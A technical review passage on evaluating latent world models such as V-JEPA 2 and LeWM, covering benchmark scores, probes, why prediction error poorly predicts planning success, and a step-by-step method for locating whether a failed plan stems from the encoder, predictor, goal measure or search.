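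V-JEPA 2 also did well at anticipating actions in kitchen videos. One second before each action began, the probe predicted which of 3,568 possible actions would come next. The correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which was built for this task. The probe received the outputs of both the encoder and the predictor, so the test covers both networks but doesn't show how much each contributed.

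For robot control, Assran and colleagues added the action-conditioned predictor and called the result V-JEPA 2-AC. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy that learns by imitating demonstrations. Each figure below covers 20 attempts, ten in each of two laboratories.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
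| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

In the reaching task, the planner used only latent distance and repeatedly brought the arm to within 4 cm of the goal. It could hardly have done this if the embeddings had lost the arm's position. Unlike a probe result, this also shows that the arm's position affects the distance the planner uses.

The success rate was higher for picking up and placing a cup than for grasping it alone, even though the longer task includes the grasp. The two intermediate goal images provided for the longer task may have helped, and with only 20 attempts the difference could also be chance.

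Later models have attempted harder versions of these tasks. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 robot platforms, using the frozen encoder of V-JEPA 2.1, V-JEPA 2's successor. Their largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking up and placing. Its pick-and-place rate is well below V-JEPA 2-AC's, but it received an image of the final result and no intermediate goals. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in only 24 of 120 trials on six difficult tasks, such as opening a drawer that a cup blocks. The paper's own planner, which starts from the same world model and improves by practising on the robot, succeeded in 64.

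Some of the standard simulated tasks are close to solved. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 96.5% on PushT, Reacher, Cube and TwoRoom, compared with 82.4% for LeWM in the same tests.

Giving the predictor random weights tests whether a planner's success depends on what the predictor learned, or whether a good search procedure and nearby goals are enough. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports this test on simulated manipulation tasks. With goal images taken from an expert's run, each five steps ahead, the planner completed 76% of episodes using the trained predictor. In a related comparison that kept the planner and the goals but gave the predictor random weights, success fell to 0.8%. The planner's success therefore depended on the learned dynamics. This control is the planning equivalent of the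 random-weights baseline for probes, and it is just as easy to run.

### What a score leaves open

A task can reveal a missing distinction only if the distinction changes the right answer. *MV-JEPA* (2026) describes further training that teaches V-JEPA encoders to relate different views of a scene. On a recognition test, the retrained encoder scored 76.57% and the original 76.74%. On a test of labeling every pixel of an image, the scores were 47.11 and 47.23. This was the intended result, since it shows that the encoder kept its old abilities, but these scores alone give no sign that its training had changed. Similarly, benchmark scores can't show whether an encoder distinguishes states that matter for safety if no benchmark includes those states.

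Systems can also reach the same score in different ways. In the Fast-JEPA tests, GC-IDM averaged a 96.3% success rate and Fast-JEPA averaged 96.5%. GC-IDM trains a network to infer the action from the current state and the goal, while Fast-JEPA searches through action sequences and compares their predicted results. An overseer can't tell from the success rate whether a system has a usable model of consequences or a good habit of choosing actions. The difference could matter when someone wants to know what would happen if the system took an action it wouldn't normally take.

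A planning success rate also depends on the whole system, not only the encoder. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2.1 completed 35.2% of a set of robot-arm tasks, and 58.3% after the researchers replaced only its predictor. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), a real robot using V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder completed 60 of 100 trials when the planner minimised latent distance. It completed 85 with a predictor trained to supply a different score, called an energy. So the 40 failures in the first setup did not show that the encoder lacked the information those trials needed.

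A model can also fail a task even when it has learned the relevant structure. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a robot policy that follows written instructions. It succeeded in 53% of attempts to pick up and place an object but in no attempts to lift one, although picking something up involves lifting it. They suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in the policy's training data.

Finally, scores depend on the conditions of the test. V-JEPA 2's pretraining data included videos from Something-Something v2 and Kinetics and photographs from ImageNet, all without labels. Assran and colleagues also selected YouTube scenes that resembled the training sets of four benchmarks, including the kitchen videos. This was fair, because they kept the benchmarks' validation videos out of the selection pool, but it means that the benchmark videos look like the training data. In the robot experiments,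 they manually tried several camera positions until they found one that worked.

Fast-JEPA's result dropped from 96.5% to 73.8% when the researchers changed the tasks without retraining the models. The TwoRoom door moved continuously, the PushT target drifted and then reversed, and the goals in Reacher and Cube switched partway through. Some of that drop comes from stricter rules for success and the time that passes while the planner computes, rather than from the unfamiliar conditions.

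Alrasheed and colleagues had a world model choose among eight actions proposed by a robot policy. This raised success from 65% to 77% on the main tasks and from 25% to 49% on new variants of familiar tasks. But with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because the policy proposed no good actions.

### Accurate orbits, wrong gravity

Astronomers could predict the planets' positions from Kepler's ellipses well before Newton explained the ellipses with a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained their models on next-token prediction, so the experiment bears on the general question of whether good prediction shows that a model has learned the right structure, but it doesn't test JEPAs.

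Their method, the inductive-bias probe, examines how a trained model generalises from a little new data. In the board game Othello, for example, a model receives a list of moves, and the true state is the board those moves produce.

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small number of games with these labels.
3. Record its answers for other games.
4. Repeat with new random labels.

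If the model represents games by their boards, it should give the same answer to two games that end in the same position, and it should often give different answers to games that end in different positions. Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after the sequence $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the answer after fine-tuning on the dataset $D$. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(X)=\hat m_D(X') \mid \phi(X)=\phi(X')\big],$$

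$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(X)=\hat m_D(X') \mid \phi(X)\neq\phi(X')\big].$$

R-IB measures whether the model makes similar predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs in different states. Vafa and colleagues report both on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

All five types of network they trained on Othello usually proposed legal moves. Yet the pretrained transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. The same network with random weights, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining lowered the ability to distinguish boards in all five types. (An untrained network can score well on D-IB simply by giving erratic answers, so the comparison needs both numbers.)

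The models tended to err by merging different boards that allow the same next moves. A model fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got the pieces wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the correct set of legal moves. The models had learned roughly what the training task required, which was only the legal moves.

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of held-out positions were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The correct law is

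$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even depend on distance. Each of five samples produced a different formula. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

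The result is a clear reason not to infer that a model has learned a law just because its predictions are accurate. It is weaker evidence that the network contained nothing resembling the law, because the test relies on fine-tuning. A model that lost this knowledge during fine-tuning would get the same result as one that never had it. An overseer who plans to fine-tune the model anyway may not care which happened.

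*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to design choices. The orbit model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and did so badly. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise to its inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. With a long history of positions, this model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force.

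This strengthens the lesson about scores, since Kepler's method and Newton's can predict the same orbit. It also gives some reason for optimism about latent world models, which work with continuous embeddings and, in LeWM's case, at most three recent frames. But neither study tested a JEPA, and no one can settle the question from the architecture alone.

### Does better prediction bring better planning?

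Planning tests are slow, so developers often use prediction error to choose among checkpoints and designs. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Joshua Cheung and Zhang He examined this practice in LeWM. They first built an error measure that didn't depend on the scale of the embeddings, using a decoder that outputs physical quantities such as the block's position and angle.

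They trained the decoder $D$ only on embeddings of real frames and then froze it. For each step, they applied it to the embedding of the real next frame, $z_{t+1}$, and to the predicted embedding, $\hat z_{t+1}$, and compared both outputs with the true physical state $s_{t+1}$:

$$E_{\text{repr}} = d\big(D(z_{t+1}),\, s_{t+1}\big), \qquad E_{\text{pred}} = d\big(D(\hat z_{t+1}),\, s_{t+1}\big), \qquad E_{\text{excess}} = E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}} .$$

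Here $d$ is the squared error in each physical quantity divided by that quantity's variance, averaged over the quantities. $E_{\text{repr}}$ is the error without prediction, which arises because the encoder dropped some information or the decoder can't read what the encoder kept. $E_{\text{pred}}$ is the error after prediction, and $E_{\text{excess}}$ is the part the predictor adds. A perfect predictor would have zero excess error, even with a poor decoder.

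The split matters in practice, as the starting values for the three tasks show.

| Task | $E_{\text{repr}}$ | $E_{\text{pred}}$ | Predictor's share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 22% |
| TwoRoom | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | over 99% |
| Cube | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.3% |

On Cube, nearly all the error arises before the predictor runs, so $E_{\text{pred}}$ is almost useless for judging prediction. The predictor was in fact poor there, and its error was higher than that from assuming that everything keeps moving at its current velocity.

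Cheung and He repeated their analysis using the plain distance between predicted and real embeddings, in case the decoder had misread the predicted ones, and reached the same conclusions.

#### One useful epoch, then none

To change the prediction error, they trained released LeWM models for five more epochs (passes through the data), with three separate runs for each task. On PushT they also tested planning after every epoch. The table shows averages over the three runs. "Sparse regions" are the parts of the workspace where the block rarely appears in the training data.

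| Extra epochs | $E_{\text{pred}}$ | Planning success | Success in sparse regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003336 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.002268 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 0.002109 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 0.002071 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 0.002026 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 0.002013 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch reduced prediction error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 points. After that, the error kept falling in every run, but planning success hardly changed. Across the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between prediction error and planning success was −0.010.

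That figure doesn't show that prediction error and planning performance had become unrelated. If planning had kept improving at the first epoch's rate, the remaining fall in error would have added only about one point, and Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation can't detect differences smaller than about four to seven points. Even if the fifteen checkpoints were independent, the result would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The experiment does show that prediction error was useless for choosing among these checkpoints.

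TwoRoom provides better evidence. Planning success there started at about 85%, so it had room to improve. Further training cut prediction error by 93%, but success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). On PushT, a 40% reduction in error came with a gain of 4.9 points. A given percentage reduction in prediction error therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in planning success across tasks.

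The objection that PushT was already too easy to improve on does not hold for the sparse regions. Before the extra training, the planner succeeded in 80% of attempts that started there, compared with 100% of those that started where data were plentiful. The model's predictions were also worse in the sparse regions, which lay mostly near the edges of the workspace. This may be the study's most useful finding for an overseer, who can decide where to test first just by counting the training data in each region. Correcting the weakness is harder. When Cheung and He resampled the training data so that 44% of it came from sparse regions instead of 27%, planning there did not detectably improve.

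#### When prediction error is a good guide

Zholus and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with RoboJEPA. Across models from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, the average error over nine predicted steps closely tracked planning success. These models differ far more than models separated by five epochs of extra training, and they all use the same frozen encoder, so their errors have the same unit. Following the model's own predictions for nine steps is also closer to what a planner does. Prediction error may separate weak models from strong ones and still fail to rank two good ones.

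The relationship also depended on how RoboJEPA was trained. On a task where the arm had to go around an obstacle, models trained to predict only two steps from their own output showed no clear trend, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. Training on ten steps in the last phase restored the trend. Size alone may not help. Alrasheed and colleagues found that a predictor 81 times larger predicted better but could not guide actions towards more distant goals.

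#### Luck in the evaluation

Planning scores vary even when the model stays the same. Cheung and He tested the released models several times, changing only the planning seed, the number that fixes the evaluation's random choices. Success ranged from 84% to 96% on PushT, from 82% to 88% on TwoRoom and from 58% to 84% on Cube. The 26-point range on Cube is more than five times the largest improvement in their study. A developer who tests an old and a new model once each could easily report a large gain that doesn't exist. Using the same seeds for both models and publishing the spread of results would prevent many of these errors.

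They nearly made a different mistake themselves by crediting a new training term with an improvement that came from training for longer. The term made the encoder include the physical state in its embeddings, and adding it appeared to cut the prediction error on TwoRoom by 92%. But they also tried five more epochs of ordinary training, which cut the error by 93%.

#### Short tests and distant goals

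In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) wrote a version of LeWM from scratch and trained it on 737,134 frames of Super Mario Bros. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, worked on episodes outside its training data and used the button presses. Its planner brought Mario to within two and five pixels of nearby goals. When Bai moved the goal further into the level, Mario could no longer reliably jump over the first major obstacle. More careful statistics would not have revealed this problem, because the earlier tests all covered short stretches of the game, where a plan that simply moves towards the goal can succeed.

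## When planning fails, is the representation, the prediction or the goal measure at fault?

When LeWM fails to reach a goal in TwoRoom, the success rate doesn't show why. The encoder may not have preserved the agent's position, the predictor may have predicted that the agent would pass through the wall, or the planning cost may have ranked a bad outcome above a good one. Each fault needs a different repair. Improving the predictor, for example, does little if the planning cost is wrong. The LeWM paper leaves the question open for TwoRoom. Later studies get closer to an answer by replacing one part of the system and holding most of the rest fixed.

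### A distance that stops growing

Joyjeet Singh's study, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, starts from a reproduction of LeWM that reached 94% of TwoRoom goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. To test whether accumulated prediction errors caused the drop, Singh ran the predictor forward under recorded actions and compared each predicted embedding with the embedding of the real frame. Even 75 steps ahead, well beyond the planner's 25-step limit, the predictor's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

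The encoder also preserved the agent's position. A linear probe trained on 350 positions predicted 150 others with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and an average error of less than two units, in an arena where two points can be more than 150 units apart.

The remaining possible fault was the goal measure, which is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the goal embedding. To test it, Singh encoded frames with the agent at known positions and compared the distances between the embeddings with the true distances between the positions.

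| True distance (units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

As distance from the goal increases, latent distance rises quickly at first, hardly changes beyond 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120. A planner more than 120 units from its goal can therefore lower its cost by moving away. Consistent with this, 26 of the 37 failed attempts at distant goals ended further from the goal than they began. The weights that LeWM's developers released show the same plateau and fall.

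Singh doesn't explain the plateau, but its height suggests a possible explanation. SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards an even Gaussian cloud. With 192 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, two random points from such a cloud are about $\sqrt{2\times192}\approx19.6$ apart. Two frames that share little may therefore be about as far apart as the shape of the cloud allows. This explanation can't be complete, because two other versions of the reproduction, trained with different settings, had no plateau.

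### Reachability and proximity

Singh then replaced the goal measure and left the encoder, the predictor and the search unchanged. One new measure used the probe to turn both embeddings into positions, then took the straight-line distance between them. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 88%. Another used a small network that takes two embeddings and estimates how many steps separate them. Singh trained the network on pairs of frames from the same recording, so it needed no positions. Success with this measure was 98%.

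The step-counting measure tracked straight-line distance less accurately, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.99, but it has an advantage when the wall separates the agent from the goal. Suppose the agent stands against the wall, the goal is 10 units away on the other side, and the door is 40 units along the wall. Walking to the door increases the straight-line distance to the goal from 10 to about 41 units, so a planner that minimises that distance will not go there. The number of steps left falls, however, because the remaining walk shrinks from about 81 units to 41.

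More generally, let $d(s,g)$ be the smallest number of steps from state $s$ to goal $g$. If the goal is reachable and the world is deterministic, some action always leads to a state $s'$ with

$$d(s',g) = d(s,g) - 1 .$$

A planner with this cost function can always find an improvement, even if it looks only one step ahead. A planner that minimises straight-line distance has no such guarantee and can get stuck wherever the route first leads away from the goal.

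To check whether the network had learned about the wall, Singh compared pairs of points that were equally far apart, some in the same room and some on opposite sides of the wall. The step-counting measure was on average 24% higher for pairs across the wall. Squared latent distance was 4% lower for them, so it slightly favoured the wrong side. This test is better evidence for the explanation than the success rates, because the gap between 88% and 98% is only five attempts out of 50. The step-counting measure also depends on the recordings it was learned from. If the recorded routes wandered, states that are close together would look far apart.

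The repair helped less with the weights from LeWM's developers. With those weights, the planner reached 14% of distant goals using the original cost, 34% using the step-counting cost and 70% using the position cost. Singh's explanation is that the step-counting network was trained on embeddings of real frames, while the planner gives it predicted ones. The network's error was 74% higher on predicted embeddings than on real ones, compared with 3% higher in the reproduction.

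Training the network on both kinds of embedding cut the difference to 11%, and the 34% already includes that correction. After this training, the network's average error on predicted embeddings was 8.2 steps, lower than the 12.9 steps in the reproduction, where planning almost always succeeded. So the average error can't explain the remaining failures. They may occur because the added training pairs followed recorded action sequences, while CEM also tries unrecorded ones.

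These results come from one simple environment, and each model was trained once. Across four of the models, success on distant goals rose from 14% to 80% as the quality of latent distance improved, but the models also differed in other settings. Singh also claims that success fell as one-step accuracy rose, but this doesn't fit the paper's figures, in which the most accurate model planned better than the second most accurate.

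Robot-arm tasks give independent evidence that the measure of closeness to the goal can be at fault. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was exact, and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from their targets. With plans five steps long, success was 92% when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. The learned model's success rate on the more distant targets was 40%, so a perfect encoder and predictor would have gained almost nothing. A hand often has to move away from its target to get into position for a grasp, and a short plan that does so scores worse. Making plans long enough to reach the target helped, and so did setting nearer subgoals.

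*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (2026) reports that in a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best goal measure based on a single latent score reached 26.5% success, while planning through waypoints reached between 78.8% and 92.7%. The paper also faults many planners for scoring the end of a plan when they carry out only its beginning before planning again. Scoring the part they would carry out fixed planning on PushT and the standard TwoRoom.

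### Splitting the prediction error

In Singh's TwoRoom model, the predictor was good enough for planning once the goal measure was right. When the predictor does limit planning, its total error doesn't show which of its mistakes matter. A planner compares action sequences that start from the same state, so Min and colleagues restored a simulator to one state many times and ran a different candidate sequence each time. They could then compare the real outcome $z_j$ with the predicted outcome $p_j$ for each of the $K$ candidates.

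Write each error as $e_j=p_j-z_j$ and the average error as $\bar e$. Then $e_j=\bar e+(e_j-\bar e)$, and expanding the square gives

$$\frac1K\sum_j\|e_j\|^2 = \|\bar e\|^2+\frac1K\sum_j\|e_j-\bar e\|^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. The term $\|\bar e\|^2$ is the shared error, which shifts the predictions for all candidates equally. The other term is the action-relative error, which is the error in predicting how the choice of action changes the result.

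A small example shows why the larger term may matter less. Suppose the embedding has two numbers and the goal is (0, 0). Action A actually leads to (1, 0) and action B to (3, 0), so A is better. The model predicts (3, 4) for A and (1, 4) for B. The table gives each outcome with its squared distance to the goal.

| | Action A | Action B | Average squared error | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
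| Real outcomes | (1, 0), cost 1 | (3, 0), cost 9 | 0 | A |
| Predictions | (3, 4), cost 25 | (1, 4), cost 17 | 20 | B |
| Shared error corrected | (3, 0), cost 9 | (1, 0), cost 1 | 4 | B |
| Action-relative error corrected | (1, 4), cost 17 | (3, 4), cost 25 | 16 | A |

Correcting the shared error removes 80% of the total error, but the planner still chooses the wrong action until the remaining 20% is corrected.

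The shared error isn't always harmless, though. If the model had moved both real outcomes by −4 along the first coordinate, it would have predicted (−3, 0) and (−1, 0), and the planner would again have picked B, this time because of shared error alone. Correcting the shared error changes the difference in cost between candidates $i$ and $j$ by

$$2\,\langle \bar e,\; p_i-p_j\rangle$$

in absolute value. What counts is therefore how far the shared error points along the differences between candidates. In the table it is perpendicular to them.

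Min and colleagues ran this comparison on four world models and four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 candidates per state. After each correction, they measured how closely the ranking by planning cost matched the ranking by physical distance from the goal, and how good the 30 candidates with the lowest planning cost were. The shared error was larger than the action-relative error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting the action-relative error improved both measures more than correcting the shared error did, although it left more total error. Correcting the shared error was not reliably better on either measure in any combination.

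The clearest case comes from an earlier, smaller sample, in which the shared error made up 92% of DINO-WM's total error on Reacher. Removing it changed the rank correlation with physical distance only from 0.633 to 0.635, while removing the other 8% raised the correlation to 0.836.

These corrections use the real outcomes, so they can help diagnose errors, but a robot couldn't apply them. Correcting the action-relative error also uses more information, because it takes 300 true differences, while correcting the shared error takes one true average. The result also doesn't always hold. In a separate study of LeWM, which carried out the average of the 30 best plans, correcting the shared error helped more than correcting the action-relative error on PushT and Reacher.

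The figure of 14 out of 16 depends on the candidate plans, which all came from the last round of a CEM search. With only four candidates per state, chosen in another way, the action-relative error was the larger part of the error in 15 of 16 combinations. An overseer should therefore split the error using the plans that the system's own planner considers.

Training can make the action-relative error hard to remove. Let $g$ be the size of the predicted differences between candidates divided by the size of the real ones, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between them. The action-relative error, as a share of the real differences, is then

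$$1+g^2-2gc=(1-c^2)+(g-c)^2 .$$

If the predicted direction is only half right, with $c=0.5$, error is lowest at $g=0.5$, where the predicted differences are half their true size. On PushT, more training with a squared-error loss reduced $g$ from 0.71 to 0.25 for predictions 20 model steps ahead, without clearly improving their direction. Min and colleagues tried six training objectives in 72 runs. Some reduced the action-relative error, but none was confirmed to improve planning more than ordinary training of the same length.

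### Real outcomes in place of predicted ones

Min and colleagues used the same simulated branches to separate errors in the predictor from errors in the goal measure. They computed LeWM's planning cost twice for every candidate, once from the predicted embedding and once from the embedding of the frame the simulator reached. The table gives the rank correlation of each cost with physical distance from the goal.

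| Task | Cost from predictions | Cost from real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| TwoRoom | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Cube | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On Reacher, the planning score ranks real outcomes almost perfectly, so prediction accounts for nearly all of the loss in performance. On Cube, using real outcomes instead of predicted ones doesn't help this model or the four others tested, so the fault is in the encoder or the distance. Only about three or four of the 30 best-scoring candidates under one score were also among the 30 best under the other, close to what random choice would give.

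Low values in this table don't mean that the planner works at random. CEM has already discarded the worst plans by its last round, and the remaining plans are harder to tell apart because they are similar. LeWM still completed 64% of Cube episodes in the same study.

The TwoRoom row seems to conflict with Singh's conclusion about the predictor, because replacing predictions with real outcomes improved the ranking. But the two studies tested different models on different actions, and a predictor can be less accurate for actions a search proposes than for recorded ones. Min and colleagues also judged TwoRoom outcomes by straight-line distance, which ignores the wall. The value of 0.30 for real outcomes is still consistent with Singh's finding that latent distance is a poor guide in TwoRoom.

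A probe allows a similar comparison without a planner. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) describes a recurrent world model, not a JEPA, in a driving simulator. A probe for obstacles scored an AUROC of 0.85 on states computed from observations. On imagined states, its score fell to 0.71 within 15 steps. The paper concludes that the prediction step loses information about the obstacle. That is the most likely explanation, but the model was trained only once, and a probe fitted to observed states may also fail to detect obstacles that imagined states still encode.

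### A solution the planner should have preferred

A planner can also fail with a good encoder, predictor and cost if its search never tries a good plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, test for this with tasks whose solution they already know. They take 30 steps from a demonstration, carry out its actions in the simulator and use the last frame as the goal image. The demonstrated actions then solve the task by construction. When the planner fails, they compute its own cost $c$ for the known solution $\bar a$ and compare that with the candidates $\mathcal C$ that the search tried. If

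$$c(\bar a) < \min_{a\in\mathcal C} c(a),$$

the cost would have chosen the solution had the search found it, and the failure is a search failure. Otherwise the cost rated a failing plan at least as highly as one that works, which Jia and colleagues call a scoring failure.

They applied the test to several models that use frozen encoders. Wall is a navigation task with one door, much like TwoRoom. Metaworld is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen.

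| Environment | Model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2-AC | 10 | 0 |

On PushT and Wall, most failures are weak evidence against the world model. *IMWM* (2026) also found that its planner still failed with perfect predictions, because none of the candidate plans it tried reached the goal. When some did, the goal measure almost always ranked one of them first.

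*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason for poor search in DINO-WM and two related models. Each prediction step covers a block of five actions, but the standard planner draws the five independently, so movements in different directions largely cancel. The average of five independent draws with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$, compared with 0.89 for the block averages in the PushT training data. When the planner instead drew one action per block and repeated it five times, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts, with the same models, goal measures and number of imagined futures.

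They conclude that the planner was responsible for at least 55% of the original failures, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. They define planner failures more broadly than Jia and colleagues do, counting any failure that another planner could have avoided with the same model and goal measure. This includes cases where the search finds a plan that the model overrates.

### Why a larger search can choose worse plans

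Metaworld provides an example of overrating. Jia and colleagues carried out several plans for each of 112 tasks with DINO-WM and computed the cost from the frames the simulator reached. This cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. When the cost was computed from the model's predictions of the same outcomes, the AUROC was 0.54. The fault was therefore in the predictions, not the goal measure.

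Predictions did even worse when plans were compared within a single task. Given one successful plan and one failed plan, the cost ranked the pair correctly 96% of the time when computed from real outcomes, but only 26% of the time when computed from predictions. A score below 50% makes sense because CEM had picked some of these plans for their low predicted cost. CEM's top-rated candidate failed 68 times, and each time the real cost was higher than predicted, typically 2.3 times as high.

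Write the predicted cost of a plan as its real cost plus an error:

$$c(a)=c_{\text{real}}(a)+\varepsilon(a).$$

A search for the lowest $c$ finds plans with a low real cost, a strongly negative error, or both. Suppose every plan the search tries is bad, with a real cost of 1, and the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. The cheapest of 100 such plans will on average appear to cost 0.50, and the cheapest of 10,000 will appear to cost 0.23. If we add one good plan with a real cost of 0.3, the search will usually choose it when there are 100 bad plans, but will usually choose a bad plan when there are 10,000. The larger search therefore makes the choice worse, even with the same model and cost function.

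Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. When errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, it hardly matters. It also depends only on errors that vary between plans, since an equal error in every cost changes no choice. (A shared error in the embeddings is different, because squaring the distance can turn it into unequal errors in the costs.)

Jia and colleagues tested the prediction by giving CEM four times as many samples. On Metaworld, DINO-WM's predicted cost fell in 108 of 112 tasks, but those falls were unrelated to changes in the real cost (a rank correlation of −0.10), and successes went from 45 to 43. On PushT, the correlation was 0.51 and successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. The contrast was weaker for JEPA-WM, whose successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, a gain that chance could explain. The experiment therefore shows that more search helped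 little on Metaworld, but not that it did much harm.

Jia and colleagues solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks by averaging the actions of the 30 most similar demonstrations, but at most 87 when they let a model choose among the same 30. The averaging needed the hand's goal position to find suitable demonstrations, and solved only 13 tasks without it.

Plans that the model rates too highly often lie outside the training data, where training has not corrected its errors. Yin and colleagues measured this on 24 PushT tasks with two planners, both of which repeated each action five times. The first carried out the plan the model rated best. About 35% of the movements in its plans were larger than any in the training data, the real cost was typically four times the predicted cost, and the planner solved six tasks. The second, CEM, carried out the average of its best plans, which evens out extreme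 movements. Only 0.7% of its movements fell outside the training range, its predicted and real costs were nearly equal, and it solved 21 tasks.

### A procedure for a failed plan

These tests fit together, because each one rules out an explanation that the next would have to assume away.

1. **Set a task with a known solution.** The overseer takes a stretch of a recording, uses its last frame as the goal and lets the system plan from its first state. The stretch must be no longer than the plans the system makes. This step needs a simulator, or a robot that someone can return to the recorded state, and a way to tell whether the plan succeeded.
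2. **Score the known solution.** If the planner's cost for it is lower than for every candidate the search tried, the search is at fault. This needs no further runs and no labels.
3. **Compare predicted and real outcomes.** If the known solution is not cheaper, the overseer carries out many different plans from the same state and computes the cost from the frames they reach. If the cost ranks the real outcomes well and the predicted ones badly, the predictor is at fault. In practice this needs a simulator, along with a physical measure of success. Splitting the prediction error needs the same simulated branches.
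4. **Probe the embedding.** If the cost ranks even real outcomes badly, a probe for the relevant variable can separate the remaining suspects. If it succeeds, as in TwoRoom, the goal measure is at fault. If it fails, the encoder has probably lost the variable or hidden it from simple readouts. This needs true values of the variable.
5. **Replace only the suspected part and plan again.** A large gain, such as Singh's rise from 26% to 98%, is the best confirmation available.

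The length limit in step 1 matters when the goal is further away than a plan can reach. In Metaworld's official test, the goal lies 100 steps ahead and the plans cover 30. In all 44 failures there, the first 30 actions of the expert's solution scored no better on the goal measure than the planner's candidates. The known-solution test would count these as scoring failures, although no 30-step plan could have reached the goal. For distant goals, the overseer should check whether the goal measure improves along a successful route.

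Step 3 needs many plans because testing the known solution alone would never reveal a fault in the goal measure. The goal image is the frame that the known solution reaches, so that solution's real cost is zero and no other plan can have a lower one. Jia and colleagues left the known solution out when they calculated the AUROC of 0.94.

An overseer without a simulator can still run two checks, neither of which needs labels. The first needs only recordings. It plots latent distance against the number of steps between frames, which could reveal a plateau like the one in TwoRoom. The second compares a plan's predicted cost with the cost of the frame the robot reached after carrying it out. If the real cost is regularly much higher, that suggests the search is choosing plans whose cost the model underestimates. This check can reveal the problem only after the robot has acted.

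More than one part can be at fault, as LeWM's TwoRoom results suggest, so fixing one may expose another problem. The part at fault can also change when only the model changes. Jia and colleagues kept PushT and the planner the same but stored DINO-WM's predictor at lower numerical precision, a common way to fit a network onto smaller hardware. At full precision, 22% of its failures on 32 tasks were scoring failures. At 6 bits the share was 80%, and at 3 bits every task failed that way. JEPA-WM's failures remained mostly search failures until 4 bits. Someone who diagnosed only the full-precision model would therefore have recommended more search for a compressed version that had begun to overrate its plans.

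## Can a model pass these checks and still miss what safety depends on?

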